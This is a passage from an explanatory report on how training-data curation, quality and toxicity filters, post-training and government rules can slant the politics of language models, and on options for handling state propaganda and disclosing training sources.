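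The last option is to give more weight to text already in the training data. Tilde repeated text in its smaller languages up to 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens and cut the ratio of Russian to Latvian text from about 8 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. A developer could do the same for independent sources within one language, but the gain is small if there are few of them. If a subject has 10 independent articles and 990 official ones, repeating the independent articles 2.5 times raises their share from 1% to about 2.5%.

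| Treatment | Independent share |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Repeat the independent articles 2.5 times | 2.5% |
| Delete 900 official articles | 10% |
| Do both | 22% |

More repetition would raise the share further, but Tilde stopped at 2.5 because a model is more likely to memorise a text word for word after three or four repetitions. Weighting also cannot help if there are no independent articles to repeat.

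Whichever source developers use, they should probably add the text early, because late additions didn't close the gap in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Added text may also improve a model's factual knowledge more than its attitudes, since there is no obvious reason to expect the effect of independent journalism to survive post-training better than the effect of the planted brand comparisons did.

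Much less text can be enough to correct chatbots that search the web. In the one answer where Mistral found no evidence that Russia had taken Volnoye, it relied on assessments by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Those assessments didn't list the village among Russia's recent captures. A single reliable page on a rumour like this could correct the answers of every chatbot that finds it, without anyone having to retrain a model or agree on a blacklist.

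## The slant that developers' own curation can add

Tilde's topic filter was a deliberate choice about politics, but most curation isn't. Developers want clean, informative text, and they keep the filters that lead to better test scores. Those filters are more likely to keep text by some writers and on some subjects, so they can slant a corpus without anyone intending it.

### What a quality classifier prefers

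A quality classifier like Olmo 3's scores each page by how closely it resembles a sample of text that the developer considers good. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would give page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*good(*x*) / (*p*good(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)),

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities of finding such a page in the good sample and on the web. Suppose biographies make up 2% of the good sample and 1% of the web, while physics lessons make up 0.5% and 0.1%. The biographies score 0.67 and the physics lessons 0.83, although biographies are four times as common in the good sample. The classifier rewards whatever is unusual on the web as well as typical of the sample.

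In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter filtering generally improved models' exam scores. But with some samples, it made models worse at predicting the good text itself than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers conclude that these classifiers work mainly by removing noise and that they measure something close to style and subject.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) showed early on, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, that quality filters affect whose writing gets into training data. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, using Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to as the examples of good text. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example,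 doubling local home values raised the average score by one point out of 100.

An article's subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Under this scoring, a ministry's long, impersonal statement about a collapsed bridge would probably rank above a short post by someone who saw it fall.

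Gururangan and colleagues also used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from factually reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in the scores. A well-edited propaganda site can therefore pass this kind of filter as easily as a good newspaper.

Later measurements confirm that subject and style affect what filters remove. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. One common set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

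In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. They tested three classifiers meant to measure educational value, and all three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages passed the usual cutoff only after the rewrite.

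A state could rewrite its own material in the style that these three classifiers score highly, but censored encyclopedias like Baidu Baike and Ruwiki are already written that way. The classifiers are for English. If Chinese and Russian ones score the same style highly, they may rank the censored encyclopedias above the forum posts that contradict them.

Filters for toxic text flag mentions of some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. Of these, a blocklist of sexual words caught 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. Two students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text, though the researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases. Filters can also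 remove more mentions of the more powerful group. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit removed about 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women.

Stranisci and colleagues also tested guardrails, models that check a chatbot's input and output for unsafe content. On sentences that no filter had flagged, 23% of the "unsafe" verdicts from Alibaba's guardrail were for political sensitivity, while those from Meta's were mostly for copyright and privacy problems. A developer who used Alibaba's guardrail to clean training data could unknowingly adopt a Chinese company's view of which subjects are sensitive.

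### Left- and right-leaning text in open corpora

None of these studies measured the politics of a whole corpus. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for the training data of three families of open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of English documents, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label included all non-political documents.

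| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main round | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later round | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, compared answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row, but there is no sign that heavier curation caused this. Ceron and colleagues describe the Falcon and Pythia corpora as the least curated, and these lean further left than Olmo 3's. The corpora also differ in age and sources, and the study has no figures for the raw web, so the comparison can't show that curation reduces the slant either. The lean is strongest in the post-training data, which developers choose or generate most deliberately.

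The labels are imperfect. In a test on American news articles, the labelling models found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may understate the imbalance. But nearly all web text is neutral, so if the models mislabelled just 1% of the neutral documents in Olmo 3's main round, those mistakes would make up about a sixth of everything they labelled as political.

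Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' stated positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. Each model responded to 239 statements from European voting advice websites, 2,160 times per statement with varied wording. For the documents, the researchers calculated

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it. The correlation between data and models averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. It ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which wasn't statistically significant, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on example answers.

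That is a close match, but each correlation rests on only eight points. The four pretraining corpora also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo's corpus about as well as they match Falcon's own. The result fits the idea that models absorb the politics of the web, but it can't show that a different choice of web text would have changed their answers, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim it can.

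### How much comes from the developer

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, blame post-training instead. They tested seven open models, each before and after post-training, on described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably, and the researchers swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out other preferences.

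Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved towards their maker's side, with Chinese companies' models moving towards China and Western companies' models away from it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from slightly against China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1. But it was the only one of the four Chinese models to end up clearly pro-China. It could also easily be chance that six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side.

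The paper's title overstates the case. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the original models may have had preferences that a forced choice didn't reveal. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already leaned the same way on policy before post-training, and Llama 2's answers changed when Waight and colleagues added Chinese scripted news. So it seems likely that pretraining text supplies attitudes, which post-training can strengthen, weaken or redirect.

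In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 finished models by asking each to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages and then judge how favourable its own description was. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

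Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities, while Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of China. Differences among American models are more informative about curation, because their developers can all draw on much the same English web. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok preferred those associated with national sovereignty and self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which doesn't fit the two companies' usual reputations.

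These differences suggest that companies' choices matter, but Buyl and colleagues didn't try to establish which choices. Having a model grade its own text is also a weakness, since a slanted model may rate its own slanted description as neutral. The phrase "creators' ideology" may suggest more intention than there was. A company can end up with a progressive or nationalist model through its choice of data or of the people who rate its answers, without intending to.

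### Ratings of news sites

A developer that wants to filter by reliability will probably use somebody else's ratings. In 2023 Hause Lin, Jana Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. A developer would therefore separate reliable sites from unreliable ones in much the same way whichever set it used, though raters can still disagree about a particular newspaper.

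Raters who agree with one another may still share a political bias, as conservative critics allege. In 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to be chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The Media Research Center, a conservative group, complains that NewsGuard gives left-leaning outlets much higher scores on average. GDI faced similar complaints after the ten American news sites it rated riskiest in 2022 were all conservative or libertarian.

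NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published, apolitical criteria to every site, such as whether it corrects its errors, and that some conservative outlets outscore liberal ones. GDI says it assesses how outlets write and operate, not their politics. A gap in average scores could come from biased raters or from real differences in reliability, so it can't show on its own whether the ratings are biased.

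Ratings by ordinary people are a better check on whether expert ratings are politically biased. In a 2019 study by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about particular outlets, but both trusted mainstream news more than hyperpartisan or fake sites. A politically balanced group's ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. This match makes it unlikely that expert ratings are merely political, but it doesn't show that they are fair to every conservative newspaper.

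Much of the research on training data depends on a single rater, Media Bias/Fact Check. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used its ratings to find that reliable outlets block AI crawlers more often, and Gururangan and colleagues also used its news ratings. A political lean in those ratings would affect all of this work.

### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments in democracies have started to set political requirements too. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and they should be nonpartisan and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks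 for them or can readily see them.

Unlike China's rules, the order sets no limits on training text and doesn't cover products sold to the public. But a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may change it for both to comply. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relied mostly on documentation. It told agencies to obtain things like a summary of the model's training and a way for users to report bad answers.

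The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. The draft would have required companies to show that their models complied and to accept government testing, or risk losing the contract, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026), in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見*. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft unworkable, arguing that the standards were vague and that a model that produces probable answers can't guarantee accurate ones. The alliance wanted the clause to require only "commercially reasonable efforts".

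The policy has gone from a presidential order to purchasing rules. The GSA issued its clause around the start of October 2026. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its own buyers guidance on the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

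Supporters of the order start from a reasonable principle, that a government shouldn't pay for a model that distorts facts to suit its maker's politics. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Supporters can also point to a Washington Post analysis, which Sun Media summarises. On about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always gave only left-leaning arguments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and arguments from both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave only right-leaning ones.

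Critics reply that the order is itself ideological. Humphreys (2025), in *It’s Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, argues that a government can't demand models free of ideology while dictating how they treat diversity programmes. Buyl and colleagues warn that rules enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse because nobody can define neutrality well.

An agency can test the order's accuracy principle by checking whether a model gets a date or a portrait right. It has no comparable test for the neutrality principle, so whoever holds office can decide whether an answer about affirmative action is neutral. The administration has already used purchasing as leverage against Anthropic. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its models after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use. The dispute was about military uses, not slanted answers,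 but it shows how much pressure a large customer can apply.

### Exclude, label or balance

Even if no filter is neutral, developers have to do something about state text. They can exclude known state outlets, but then whoever compiles the list decides what is left out. A developer who excluded every outlet that WorldStateMedia labels as controlled would lose old Voice of America reports and Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service along with Russian and Chinese propaganda.

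Supporters of exclusion can reply that lists take little effort to make, that anyone can inspect them, and that a site like Pravda's, which only copies other people's posts, contributes nothing worth keeping. This is convincing for a short list, but a long one would remove more useful text, especially in a small language like Uyghur, where much of the available text comes from state media. A developer could test exclusion by training two small models, one with the listed sites and one without. If the two models gave nearly the same answers about the state, perhaps because reprints on other sites had got through, exclusion would have failed.

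The second option is to keep everything and label it, for instance by adding a line to each page that names the publisher and its owner. Someone still has to decide who counts as state-controlled, but a wrong label is easier to correct than a deletion, and the model can still learn what a government claims. The pages are hard to find, though, because labels based on web addresses would miss official text reprinted on other sites.

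It's also doubtful that labels change what models learn. In the *Believe It or Not* experiments, models absorbed claims from documents clearly marked as false. A label naming the publisher might work better or worse. A developer could test this by training one model on labelled text and another on unlabelled text, then asking both about the claims without mentioning any source. If the first model repeated the claims as readily as the second, the labels would not have helped. Labels are more promising in retrieval, where a chatbot can show them to the user, though the assistants in the Latvian audit rarely did.

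Balancing by viewpoint is the most ambitious option. It appeals to people who distrust both blacklists and the web's existing mixture, because it doesn't automatically give the most weight to whoever writes the most. To balance the left- and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main round, the developers would have to drop about 44% of the left-leaning ones or repeat the right-leaning ones 1.77 times. They would also have to decide which viewpoints count and what share each deserves. Equal shares make some sense for tax policy, but for a hospital bombing they would give a defence ministry's denial half of the text, however weak its evidence.

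Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal, partly because it would require including defences of Nazism. Balancing would clearly have failed if the model began to treat established facts as open questions, or if post-training brought back the original slant.

For state propaganda, a short exclusion list combined with labels in retrieval looks better than balancing, mainly because outsiders can check the list and the labels. A developer who adopts this approach still makes a political choice about which states and outlets to distrust.

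### What developers have to disclose

Buyl et al. and Ceron et al. both recommend transparency over enforced neutrality. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

In the European Commission's template for the summary, companies name large public datasets, describe their own crawlers, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A reader could therefore check whether a large state broadcaster is among a company's main sources.

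The summary will be much less useful for measuring a slant. It doesn't have to include the pages that quality filters removed or how often the developer repeated the rest. Official text reprinted on a machinery manufacturer's site would appear only under the manufacturer's domain, if at all. A list of sources also can't show which articles a censor deleted before the crawl.

Developers can disclose far more than this. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, names the source datasets and the filters, so outsiders can see that two of the English web datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, went through the same educational classifier, the one that gave higher scores to Wikipedia-style rewrites. Datasets with different names can therefore share the bias of a single filter. With Olmo 3, researchers can also search the training text itself, which let Ceron and colleagues compare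 its pretraining and post-training data.

If developers fully disclose a filter's classifier, a state can test its articles against it and rewrite them until they pass. Developers could reduce that risk by instead publishing the filter's effects, such as how many pages it removed by language, subject and outlet. Those figures would also be more useful than the filter's code for finding out whether the filter has a political slant.
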